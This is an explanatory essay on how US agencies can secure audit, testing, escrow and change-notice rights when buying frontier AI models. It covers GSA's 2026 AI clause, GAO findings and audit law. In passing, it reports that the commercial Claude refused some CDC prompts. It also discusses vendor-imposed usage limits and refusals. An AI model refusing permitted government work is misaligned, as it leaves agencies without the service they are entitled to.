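# Audit rights and escrow in government contracts for frontier AI models

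## What a public buyer of a frontier model receives and what it cannot see

Audit rights and escrow are contract terms that protect a buyer who depends on something the seller controls. An audit right lets the buyer, or a third party named in the contract, examine the vendor's records, systems or staff. Under escrow, the vendor deposits material with a third party, who gives it to the buyer if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor's insolvency. Both are much older than AI, but they matter to it now because governments buy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time), mostly as a hosted service. Staff type into a web page, or the agency's software sends requests over a programming interface, and the answers come back from computers that the vendor or a cloud company runs, so the agency never holds the model.

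Much public work already depends on this arrangement. In September 2026, the US government's central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), estimated that its AI agreements had expanded access to such tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

### Inside the service

The service runs on a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better on whatever the developer is measuring. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. It might teach the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or handle one customer's kind of work. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it produces a different model, even if the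 name stays the same.

Even an expert learns rather little about how a model will behave from reading its weights. To find out, people run the model or consult its training records, the logs and documents that show what data the developer used, how it filtered that data, which settings it chose and how intermediate versions of the model did on tests.

Users never interact with the weights alone. The vendor adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input), filters that screen requests or answers, tools such as web search, and settings such as how much computing the model may use for a reply. The weights and these additions make up the production system, which is what the agency pays for.

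In an ordinary hosted service, the vendor can change any part of the production system without the buyer noticing. It can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, put new weights behind an unchanged product name, tighten a filter, or send some requests to a smaller and cheaper model. Staff may feel that the answers have got worse, but a model's answers to the same question vary, so it takes systematic testing to confirm this. Vendors often offer dated versions, which helps, but the buyer still has to trust that the label matches the model being served. The vendor can't later change the data used to train a given set of weights, but the buyer never saw that data.

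Agencies also want some of this change. When GSA (2025) announced its first agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it offered agencies frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". An agency that accepts those updates accepts that the product it uses a year later will probably not be the one it tested.

A vendor's control over a deployed model depends on where the model runs, and some of the best public evidence comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, covering lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A department memorandum warned that the military would be operating a "black box" whose maker might disable it or alter its behaviour during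 an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected that account on evidence the government did not rebut. Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the department or a main contractor, after which it could not access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the department's prompts. That copy was static, so changing it meant training a replacement, which cloud providers and the department tested before approving it for use.

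Few civilian customers have anything like this. The same order describes a 2025 incident in which the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That version has safeguards that can detect, and sometimes interrupt, activity that Anthropic considers harmful. The version for national security users only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Two agencies that both use Claude can therefore be using different production systems.

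A frozen copy of a model also goes out of date. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Claude under a different statute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November, after Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog account that quotes the opinion, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The engineering point seems right, whatever the merits of the legal holding. A buyer that wants current models has to keep accepting new weights, each set produced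 by a process the buyer did not watch.

### Routes of purchase

The most direct route is a contract between the agency and the developer. Alder (2026) reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave notice in October 2026 that it intended to award Anthropic such a contract without competition. The agency can ask the developer for any terms, and the developer itself is bound by those it agrees to.

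More often, agencies buy through a reseller. In late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the agency's current label for AI) directed buyers to the reseller for the Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI offers. Carahsoft is one such reseller for OpenAI's product, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* directs agencies to contact Carahsoft for a price. A reseller has invoices and licence records but no model weights or training records. If a cloud provider hosts the model, the chain includes another company. An audit right against the reseller covers only the reseller unless the contract also contains a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to impose the term on its own suppliers.

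In the Pentagon dispute, the terms that mattered most to the department were in an agreement between two other parties. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department had been using Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms, and those partners had agreed to the usage policy that the department later found intolerable. One complaint in the memorandum was that Anthropic had questioned a use that its contract with the department's prime contractor clearly allowed.

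Agencies can also order from a government-wide schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors run by GSA. This is faster because the contract terms are already set. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) reports that each agency would otherwise face months of negotiation. Agencies often order from the schedule through a reseller, so they deal directly with neither the developer nor whoever negotiated the terms.

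In exchange for speed, the agency accepts those terms largely unchanged. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, describes how officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help draft hazard mitigation plans but could not meet their deadlines by awarding a new contract. They used an existing one, then found that its terms gave them no way to require the vendor to test the product after award. Agencies may also have little bargaining power on this route. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, described an October 2026 offer from Anthropic that gives agencies 40% off usage charges with no minimum purchase. An agency that has not committed to spend anything is poorly placed to ask for special inspection rights.

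The other transaction agreement is a US government agreement outside the ordinary procurement rules, often used for prototypes. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed four of these with leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The chain can be as short as in a direct contract, but it can grow later if the model reaches its users through a contractor's platform. GAO notes that such agreements don't always include the provisions that an ordinary contract contains by default. Officials therefore have to decide which protections to write in, and any they forget will be missing, though audit access has its own rules.

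### Three instruments and two aims

Audit rights in government contracting owe much to cost-reimbursement contracts. When the government agrees to pay what the work costs, it needs to see the books to check that the costs are real, so auditors traditionally examined mostly financial records.

Software escrow addressed a different risk. Companies relied on programs they had licensed without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, so nobody could repair the programs if the vendor went out of business. To cover that risk, the vendor deposited the code with a third party.

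The remaining instrument is data rights, which in US government contracts are the government's licences to use, copy and disclose technical data and software. Defence buyers keep equipment for decades and want to maintain it themselves or hire someone other than the original maker to do so. GAO has found that the Pentagon reported lower readiness and higher upkeep costs on weapons where it lacked the data rights it needed. The extent of these rights depends partly on who paid for development and on whether the product is commercial. Frontier models are commercial products developed largely with private money, so the government starts from a weak position.

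These instruments serve two aims that people tend to confuse. Verification is checking that something the vendor has said is true, and continuity is keeping a service running when the vendor can't or won't supply it. An agency can hold a sealed copy of the weights without knowing whether the model behaves as promised, and even an audit of every training record won't keep the service running if the vendor stops supplying it. Audit rights mainly serve verification. Escrow and data rights developed around continuity, though a well-drafted deposit can serve both aims.

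The notice for the HHS award described the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Alder that it looked like an admission of dependence on one vendor. That concern applies whether or not Claude does what Anthropic says it does.

The government can also cut off its own access to a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that when the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, GSA immediately suspended the Claude models on its shared AI platform, and other agencies blocked access within days. Anthropic had not gone bankrupt or withdrawn any products, so an escrow agreement that released the weights only on insolvency would not have released them.

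A buyer that cares about both aims has four questions to settle:

1. **Does the model behave as promised?** This is about the production system, filters and system prompt included, on the agency's own kind of work.
2. **Is the model in service the one the buyer tested?** Good results in March are no help if the vendor replaced the weights in April.
3. **What did the developer train it on?** Testing gives only indirect clues, so the answer has to come from records or from people.
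4. **What can the buyer still inspect or run if the vendor leaves?** Weights alone may not be enough, since someone also needs the surrounding software, suitable hardware and permission to use them.

### What federal buyers told GAO

A GAO study published in April 2026 gives the fullest official picture of how US agencies cope with such purchases. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA), and GSA. At all of them except Commerce, it also examined purchases in detail, 13 in total, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. To identify common problems, GAO grouped the challenges raised by a majority of the five agencies into six areas, then confirmed that each area was an issue at all five.

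The six areas are access to technical experts; protection of government data and intellectual property rights; slow acquisition timetables and traditional contract approaches; defining requirements and contract terms; early testing and continuous evaluation; and price.

The data rights problems that officials described mostly concerned their own data and the model's outputs. FEMA staff who used AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images could not share the results with state and federal partners, because they had not obtained the necessary rights when the contract was awarded. The team behind Maven, a Pentagon programme that picks out potential targets in imagery, held a two-day summit on data rights for lawyers, programme staff and contracting officers, and still wanted more training on the clauses afterwards. Some officials thought the government should prioritise owning data over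 acquiring algorithms. That is reasonable for an agency with valuable data of its own, but it does not help the agency find out what data the developer used to train the model.

Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because the services vary so much. GSA staff were running performance tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. Maven's managers had learned that they could not hold vendors to account for weekly deliverables without clear requirements in the contract, and were adding performance metrics before awarding follow-on work.

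The shortage of experts makes the other problems harder. An office gets little use from an audit right if nobody there can read a training log. VA officials buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled even to set the criteria for choosing a vendor. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a lack of data scientists and cybersecurity specialists delayed acquisition tasks.

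The study provides limited evidence about frontier models. GAO says its sample does not support generalisation, and only four of the 13 purchases involved generative AI. The contracts it analysed also predate the government-wide deals of August 2025. In places the report describes AI systems as continuing to learn from new data after delivery, which follows a definition in federal statute but does not describe the deployed Claude models in the court record. A buyer of those models has to watch for the vendor replacing the model more than for the model changing by itself.

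Still, officials at all the agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI, and vetted contract terms would help. GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, GSA and VA each require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including contract clauses, and share them through a common repository. All four agreed. GAO's summary page for the study lists all the recommendations as open.

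## Starting from existing AI contract clauses

An official who wants inspection rights in an AI contract can now start from a published text. In 2026 GSA wrote a standard clause for buying large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), covers many things, including the government's right to test the system it is paying for. That right is close to what FEMA's officials found missing from the contract they had used.

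GSA published drafts in March and June before finalizing the text at the end of September. Vendors and their trade groups commented on both drafts, and the changes between versions show which kinds of access they were willing to give and which they opposed.

### Which contracts carry the clause

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its regulations that it can make before any formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. Koses (2026) explained in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the July version of GSA's deviation memo RGO-2026-01, that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, and that a formal rulemaking with public comment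 is supposed to follow. As of October, GSA had announced no dates for the rulemaking. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers dated 27 November, Zava (2026) still described it as yet to come.

Contracting officers may also add the clause to an existing contract, but GSA's rules call for "appropriate consideration", which means giving the vendor something in return. The government gives up less if it asks for these rights before signing.

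The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause's scope. The clause covers chatbots, agentic systems (AI that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) and LLM-enabled office software, provided that the LLM is a material feature and that government data goes into it or comes out of it. It does not apply if a contractor only uses an LLM internally. Where it applies, it overrides the vendor's terms of service, including any that users accept by clicking a button. This is useful because a hosted service usually comes with many pages of standard terms.

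The clause binds only GSA's contracts, as the law firm PilieroMazza noted of the June draft. GSA planned to add it to the government-wide schedule in an update set for 6 November, so agencies that order from the schedule should get it automatically. A department that awards its own contract or signs an "other transaction" agreement gets the terms only if it adds them itself.

Buyers outside the United States can start from other model clauses. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, revised in 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model AI clauses. Buyers can choose whether to use these templates, whereas GSA's contracting officers must include GSA's clause, which gives vendors less room to ask for its removal.

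### The right to run tests

GSA's strongest access term is a right to test. The March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let the government run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The government could test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chose.

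The tests were to run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Under that wording, the buyer tests the whole production system, including its filters and system prompt, and a vendor could not comply by offering a bare model over a separate connection. Zava gives companies the same advice, reasoning that a demonstration elsewhere would not show how the service they will use behaves.

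One paragraph of the March draft also classed GSA's benchmarks and test data as government data, and another barred contractors from training models on government data. So a vendor that learned the test questions, which pass through its servers every time the agency runs them, could not lawfully train the model to answer them. Anyone adapting the clause should keep both paragraphs.

The final version keeps the right to test but weakens the duty that makes testing practical. The March version required the contractor to "provide tools and interfaces" for automated testing. Under the final text, according to Zava, the contractor must make best efforts to provide them. A missing interface would have been a breach under the March wording, but now the agency must also show that the contractor did not try hard enough, and the contractor holds most of the evidence. American courts disagree on whether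 "best efforts" demands more than "reasonable efforts", a term GSA uses elsewhere in the clause. A buyer can avoid this dispute by naming the interface in the contract and running one benchmark through it before award.

An automated assessment sends inputs to the system and scores its outputs, so it can show how the system behaves on the cases the agency included. It gives the agency no access to weights, training records or staff. The March draft also left open who pays for the computing. An agency on usage-based pricing should assume it will pay for its own test requests unless the contract provides otherwise, and a large benchmark rerun every week could become a noticeable part of the bill.

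The March draft let an ordering agency and a contractor agree to change some paragraphs for a particular order, including those on intellectual property and model changes. GSA did not include the paragraphs on testing and documentation, so a hurried agency could not give them up for a discount. This protection is sensible to copy into any framework agreement that many offices will order from.

### Documents on request

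GSA relied on documents for anything testing cannot reveal. The March draft required the contractor to provide, on request and in confidence, material covering the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", its known biases and limitations, its performance figures and its testing methods. It also called for system cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's abilities and risks, and any other information the government needed to monitor the system or complete an AI impact assessment. Agencies must complete these assessments under memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies.

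The list is long, but the paragraph's opening words limit it to "existing commercial documentation or disclosures" sufficient to show compliance. On a natural reading, the contractor did not have to write anything new, so if a developer had never documented how it filtered its training data, the agency would have had nothing to ask for. The clause also fell short of an audit right, because the contractor decided which documents answered the agency's request, and the government could not inspect the training logs for anything the contractor had left out.

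In June GSA narrowed the duty further by providing that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed the trade-secrets exemption among the draft's key protections for contractors. That exemption could be wide, because developers treat their data mixtures, filtering methods and training settings as trade secrets, and these are what the training records contain. The exemptions for source code and weights matter much less, because an expert can learn little about a model's behaviour by reading its weights.

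Neither Zava nor Will mentions the exemption when describing the final clause, so a buyer should look for it in the text attached to its contract before relying on the documentation paragraph. The contractor must still provide some documents on request. These include its methods for testing for political bias, according to Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'*, a report on reactions to the final text.

The March draft also barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements". An agency without its own specialists would want to share these documents with a laboratory or consultant, but it is doubtful that the wording allows this. Naming the outside reviewer in the contract as a recipient bound by the same confidentiality would easily resolve the doubt.

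### Warning of changes

GSA's answer to silent replacement of models is a pair of duties, and they work on different timetables.

Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. These periods did not change between March and the final text. The overlap is meant to let the agency run its cases through both models and check whether the new one still meets its needs.

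GSA's March draft did not define "major" or "minor". Vendors choose their own version numbers, and a release that a developer considers a small update can behave quite differently on some narrow government task. An agency could define a major version by what has changed, for example any new set of weights. It should also settle when the window opens and which connection its staff can use for testing, as Zava recommends to private buyers.

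Thirty days' notice is less than at least one leading developer already gives the public. Zava points out that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice when it told them on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November. He also found that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tool on the same day. An agency that had built its tests inside such a tool would have had to rebuild them just when it needed them. Buyers can avoid this by keeping their test cases and scoring code on their own systems.

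The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. This duty covers changes to the service as well as the model, so it should apply to a rewritten system prompt or a loosened filter even if the product name stays the same.

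But the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the problem, so the agency may hear about a change after its staff have worked with it for weeks or months. The contractor also decides whether there is a problem. If a vendor changes the weights and believes the result is better, or never checks, it owes no notice, and the agency still doesn't know whether the model in service today is the one it tested. A stricter term would require notice of every change to the weights, system prompt or filters, good or bad. Vendors that adjust their filters daily would object to the paperwork, with some reason, and an automatic log of changes that the agency can read would probably suit both sides better than written notices.

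The requirements are even looser for contractors that do not make the model. If another company decides to retire it, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days of hearing about it, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. This is fair to resellers, which can't keep a developer's model available themselves. But the government most often buys through resellers, so it may not get the 30 days unless the developer has promised them to the reseller.

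### Records of an agent's steps

When an AI agent searches files, calls other programs and then drafts a decision, the buyer can learn little from the final answer about what the agent did. GSA's March text therefore required the system to summarise its intermediate steps, give reasons whenever it routed a request to one model rather than another, and attribute every retrieved source with links and excerpts.

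CGP (2026), a coalition of companies that sell to the government, objected in August that integrators, who build systems around someone else's model, cannot compel the model's maker to disclose such steps. GSA partly accommodated the objection. According to Zava, the final text requires the contractor to provide a summary of recorded actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If the capability does not exist at award, the contractor may offer an interim method and make best efforts to develop the capability. The summary must be available through a documented programming interface, with an audit trail for administrators.

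GSA rightly added a caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The useful entries in such a record are those that ordinary software writes, such as which file the agent opened and when, which an investigator can compare with other logs. A model's own account of why it opened the file is weaker evidence. The exception for functions that the system does not record is troubling, because it favours the vendor that logs least. An agency can list the events it wants logged and make logging them a condition of award.

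When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, along with all copies and backups, and must document the deletion. GSA wrote this requirement to protect privacy, but it also removes materials the agency might need to investigate an old decision or keep a customised system running. The agency can prevent this by directing otherwise in writing before the deletion.

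### Companies behind the contractor

Most agencies buy through a reseller or an integrator, so how far these duties reach depends on the flow-down terms, which pass the contractor's duties on to other companies. In March GSA made the contractor responsible for compliance by every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not it was a subcontractor. By June GSA was assigning duties according to each company's role. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, objected: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

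GSA largely accepted this. According to Wiley, the final version requires the contractor to pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles that data itself.

The rule makes sense for protecting data, which is the clause's main purpose, but it suits verification badly. A developer may hand its model to a cloud company and never see a government prompt, as the district court found Anthropic had done with the military's copy of Claude. Under GSA's definition, that developer does not seem to be a subcontractor, although only it holds the training records. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but it need only use best efforts in vetting its AI subcontractors, and it can demonstrate compliance partly with their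 signed attestations. A buyer who wants answers about training should name the developer in the flow-down and place the duty on whoever trained the model.

### What vendors fought over

Several other terms moved between March and September, mostly in the vendors' favour.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors maximise use of LLMs under US control | Foreign-control rules need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
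| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow Unbiased AI Principles | Principles kept | Mostly replaced by "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

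For its ban on foreign AI, GSA took the definition of an American AI system from M-25-22, an OMB memorandum on buying AI. CGP replied in April that even companies headquartered in the United States use training data from abroad, overseas developers and open-source components maintained by international communities. Taken literally, the ban might have excluded every frontier model. GSA gave way in June. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the replacement as a set of criteria, such as whether a US company develops and runs the model and whether a foreign government could compel the company to disclose government data.

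That left the makers of open models, who publish their work for anyone to download and often have no contract with the seller. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). GSA exempted open-source components and fully open models from the foreign-control flow-down. Makers of fully open models publish the code and training data as well as the weights, and models with only published weights got no exemption. The distinction makes sense for verification, because outsiders can examine how a fully open model was made but would have to guess from the weights alone. This exemption is the only place where GSA rewards developers for making their training inspectable.

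An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles". The neutrality terms in GSA's March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that a model must not favour. Companies disliked the principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), and so did civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). When nearly all of the neutrality terms were removed, Jessica Tillipman responded with "Hallelujah" and called the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

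Those civil liberties groups have mixed views on strong government access. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that evaluating models for bias is something "we very much do want". She worried about the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which GSA kept in the final text and which officials could use against views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT preferred the pared-back version to the earlier one, but thought that an official could still try to coerce a vendor. They have a point about the drafting. If officials alone choose the criteria and can suspend use at any time, a vendor may start adjusting its model to please them. Publishing the criteria in advance, while keeping the test questions secret, would address much of the concern without giving up the test.

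The case for stronger access rests on the buyer being a government agency. Vendors told GSA that the June draft departed from ordinary commercial practice, and CGP added that this ran against the administration's wish to adopt commercial AI. These objections are accurate but incomplete, because commercial practice left FEMA with a product it could not have tested after award, and an agency that helps decide benefit claims owes the public explanations that a private customer does not. A stronger objection came from the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, which welcomed many of the final changes but warned that several areas could still keep companies out of the public market. If the best developers stay away, the agency will have strong rights but a worse model. The largest developers seem unlikely to leave over a benchmark interface, though they might over a demand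 for training records.

Testing itself drew surprisingly little of this criticism. The law firm Alston & Bird grouped the comments at GSA's July listening session into six topics, including data ownership, scope and human oversight, and the government's right to run its own benchmarks was not one of them. Vendors did care about the product's internals. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) welcomed clearer wording that companies own their weights and training data. This suggests that an agency with limited bargaining power can get behavioural testing fairly easily, and should save its effort for negotiating over the records.

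The last two rows of the table concern what the government can do when a vendor falls short. The right to suspend is broader in the final version than in either draft, since the government no longer needs to cite a performance problem. But an agency on a pay-as-you-go contract could always have stopped using the product, and suspension does not get it a missing document. The cap on decommissioning costs, which are the costs of removing the system after a termination for cause, is a real concession to vendors. On a $2 million order, the vendor owes at most $500,000, however much the agency spends on moving to another product. In the March draft, liability for these costs was uncapped but applied only to breaches of the neutrality principles, so a vendor that obstructed a test would not have owed them.

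### The Pentagon's fight over freedom of use

GSA wrote its March draft against the background of a harder negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the draft's release just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", in which the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Few customers have more leverage over a technology company than the US military, and the Pentagon used nearly all of it, even declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

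The department's case was about command, because a force that builds an AI model into its operations does not want a supplier deciding which lawful missions the model may serve. Anthropic argued that it had kept only two limits, on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and that it could not interfere with the military's copy of the model.

Both limits concerned what the department could do with Claude, and lifting them would not have given it any new information about the model. Inspection came up only indirectly, when the department complained of a "black box", but its chosen remedy was to exclude the vendor. The department already had some access through its tests of each new version.

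GSA then asked civilian vendors for much the same freedom. Its March draft included an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. GSA had dropped both terms by June, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It instead accepted a licence limited to the purposes of each contract or order and to the features the vendor sells commercially.

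The September ruling from the appeals court in Washington makes the Pentagon's focus on permission to use the model for any lawful purpose look odd. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's power to shape each new version through training. If that is the danger, broader permission does not reduce it. The department would need to know how the developer trained the new version, or at least test it thoroughly before relying on it. A defender of the exclusion could answer that inspection would not reveal a well-hidden behaviour, so a military that distrusts a developer should buy elsewhere. That may be right when the department believes a vendor is hostile, but switching vendors otherwise helps little because the department hasn't observed the next vendor's training either.

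## Securing the right to examine the vendor's records

GSA's clause lets the contractor choose which documents to provide when the government makes a request. An audit right gives that choice to the auditor. US law has required such a right in many government contracts since 1951, but Congress wrote the requirement to catch overcharging. It probably doesn't cover a developer's training records, so a buyer who wants those has to name them in the contract.

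### The standard clause

The right grew out of the Korean War, when inflation left many defence contractors with fixed prices that no longer covered their costs. In January 1951 Congress gave President Truman emergency power to renegotiate their contracts. To deter profiteering, Congress also let GAO inspect the books of companies that got relief. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted this history in *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983), its main ruling on the subject.

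Later in 1951 Representative Hardy sponsored a permanent version for contracts that agencies negotiate rather than award by sealed bid. His bill opened any "pertinent" records to examination. Representative Hoffman complained of "unnecessary snooping expeditions" and proposed inserting "directly" before "pertinent". Hardy did not object, and the House adopted the change without debate.

The main version today is a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchases. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020) gives different people different rights:

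- If the price depends on the contractor's costs or hours, the contracting officer may examine all records that support those costs, and may inspect the plants doing the work.
- If the contractor had to certify its cost or pricing data, the contracting officer may examine the records behind them.
- If the contract requires cost, funding or performance reports, the contracting officer may examine the supporting records.
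- Whatever the pricing, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, may examine "directly pertinent" records of transactions related to the contract.

Access normally lasts until three years after final payment, or longer if there is a termination or an unresolved dispute. Records can be in any form, including computer data. But GAO's right of access does not require the contractor to create or keep records it would not otherwise keep, so the record an auditor wants may not exist.

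GAO has also had the right to interview staff since 2009, when the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2008-026, GAO Access to Contractor Employees* (2009) implemented a new statute. The interviews must concern the transactions under audit, and the right covers only current employees, which excludes an engineer who left last month. Congress went further for contracts paid from that year's economic stimulus. A second rule in the Federal Register (2009) let agency inspectors general, the departments' independent watchdogs, examine records and interview the main contractor's officers and employees. The wording for those contracts also omits Hoffman's "directly", though it is unclear how much weight a court would give the omission.

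A single cost-based item can give auditors access to records on much of a contractor's other work. HPM had a Department of Energy contract with both fixed-price and cost-based items, and the department's auditors asked for cost records on both. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals held that clause 52.215-2 entitled them to all of these records. Johnson, Pachter and colleagues (2024), in *HPM Corp*, objected that auditors can check overhead rates without knowing which costs belong to which contract, and that the board had left the clause's scope to the auditors' judgment. They may be right about the accounting, but a contractor dealing with a civilian agency has to plan around the board's reading.

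### Inspectors general and subpoenas

The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets an inspector general subpoena documents necessary for the office's work from anyone outside the federal government, even if no contract clause grants access. The inspector general can therefore subpoena a developer that has a contract with a reseller but not with the agency, and may ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. In most departments this power covers only documents, but the Pentagon's inspector general can also compel witnesses to testify.

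GAO has had subpoena power since 1980; before that, it could only sue to enforce the access clause. GAO uses its subpoena to enforce a right of access it already has by law or agreement, whereas an inspector general's subpoena rests on the statute itself. Courts still check that either kind of subpoena is limited in scope, relevant in purpose and not unduly burdensome.

An inspector general decides independently what to investigate, so a contracting officer can't order a subpoena to find out what changed in last week's model. Subpoenas are suited to suspected fraud, such as a vendor lying about its safety tests, but work poorly for routine checks.

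### Four drug contracts at catalogue prices

In 1973 the drug company Merck signed three fixed-price contracts with the Defense Supply Agency and one with the Veterans' Administration. It sold the agencies standard products at prices based on its public catalogue or on competition. Nobody bargained over the prices, and the government did not ask for cost data.

In August 1974 the Comptroller General invoked the access clause and demanded Merck's records of materials, labour, overhead and other corporate costs. GAO wanted to study the economics of the drug industry, partly at the urging of two senators. The government conceded that it had no reason to suspect fraud or unreasonable prices. Merck refused and went to court.

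The government argued that records of Merck's general expenses were pertinent because Merck used income from these contracts to help pay them. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, replied that this theory would let GAO inspect Merck's purchases of raw materials for an unrelated product, or of another company's shares, and would leave Hoffman's word "directly" with no effect.

The majority limited access to records of direct costs, which a company can readily attribute to the specific product. These included materials, labour, quality control, plant overhead, royalties and delivery. A seller has to cover these costs to avoid a loss, so they influence even a catalogue price. The government could not examine records of research and development, marketing, distribution or administration costs unless Merck had itself allocated those costs to the contract. O'Connor accepted that these expenses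 also influence prices, but any division of them among products is somewhat arbitrary, and the records would expose much of Merck's private business. These objections would not apply to a company that charges its costs to the government.

Four justices dissented in part, in opposite directions. Justice White, joined by Justice Marshall, would have let GAO examine records of any cost it could show "likely had a direct and substantial impact" on the price. By one estimate, direct costs made up only about 9% of the price of a drug. An auditor who sees only those costs can't tell whether the price is fair, which was much of what Hardy had wanted GAO to find out.

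Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have given GAO access to fewer records. He argued that the statute covers records pertinent to the contract, and that Merck and the government had never made costs part of their bargain. Merck's research notes, formulas and other trade secrets might be pertinent to the product, and might help the government judge its purchasing, but in his view GAO still could not examine them. It could check that Merck had a genuine catalogue price, sold substantial quantities to the public at that price, delivered the product specified, and received no more than it was due.

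White better explains why Congress passed the law, although his test would have sent many disputes to court. O'Connor told anyone who wanted wider access to ask Congress. GAO had already tried that, but the 1973 and 1974 Senate bills to widen its powers never left committee. Congress has since added a right to conduct interviews, but the clause still contains the words "directly pertinent."

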